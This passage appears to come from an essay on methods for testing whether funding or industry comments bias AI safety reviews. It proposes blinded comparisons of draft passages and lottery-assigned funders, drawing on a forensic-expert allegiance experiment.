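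Drafts can show when a conclusion changed, as they did for Sullivan's review of infant deaths. The UK government states that industry had no influence over the content of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and also that industry leaders gave valuable input on it. Both statements could be true. To check whether company comments made the report more reassuring, an investigator would show coders the earlier and later versions of each passage, unlabeled and in random order, and ask them to choose the more reassuring one. The investigator would then compare passages that companies had commented on with passages that drew comments only from academics or nonprofits.

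If passages became more reassuring after company comments, that would be good evidence that the comments had an effect. Companies sometimes correct real mistakes, so a separate panel should check the changed passages against the evidence. If the passages did not change, the comments probably had little effect on that report, but writers may have softened their first drafts because they knew companies would read them.

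### Assigning the funding at random

The best way to find out whether payment changes conclusions is to assign the payer at random. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment of this kind with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The researchers paid them to score the same offenders' files for risk, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were on the prosecution's side tended to give higher scores. The largest difference between the two sides was 0.85 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large.

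Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that lawyers in real trials may pick experts who already agree with them, so a difference between the two sides' experts does not show that being hired changed anyone's opinion. Assigning experts to sides by lottery rules out such selection as the explanation. In follow-up surveys, the experts often recognised bias as a general problem but not in themselves, so asking reviewers whether their funding influenced them would not be enough.

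For AI, an independent body could collect equal sums from an AI company, a safety philanthropy and a government research council. It would recruit teams of reviewers, record their views using Field's statements and then randomly assign each team a funder. Every team would be told truthfully who was paying, and would get the same question, studies, fee and deadline. Blinded coders would classify the written conclusions. Each team would also estimate a probability, which is more informative than a yes or no.

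Detecting a difference of 0.85 standard deviations would take about 22 teams per funder. Detecting a difference of 0.4 would take about 100 per funder, which may be too expensive unless each "team" is one person reviewing a short set of studies. A second lottery could select half of the drafts for funders to comment on, to test whether their comments change the conclusions.

If teams paid by different funders reached different conclusions from the same evidence, that would show that knowing who pays can change what reviewers conclude. It would not show how much of the existing literature this effect explains, because companies normally choose whom to fund. If the teams' conclusions did not differ, that would be evidence against a large effect from a single payment, but it would show little about people who have worked for a company for ten years, own its shares or hope for another grant.
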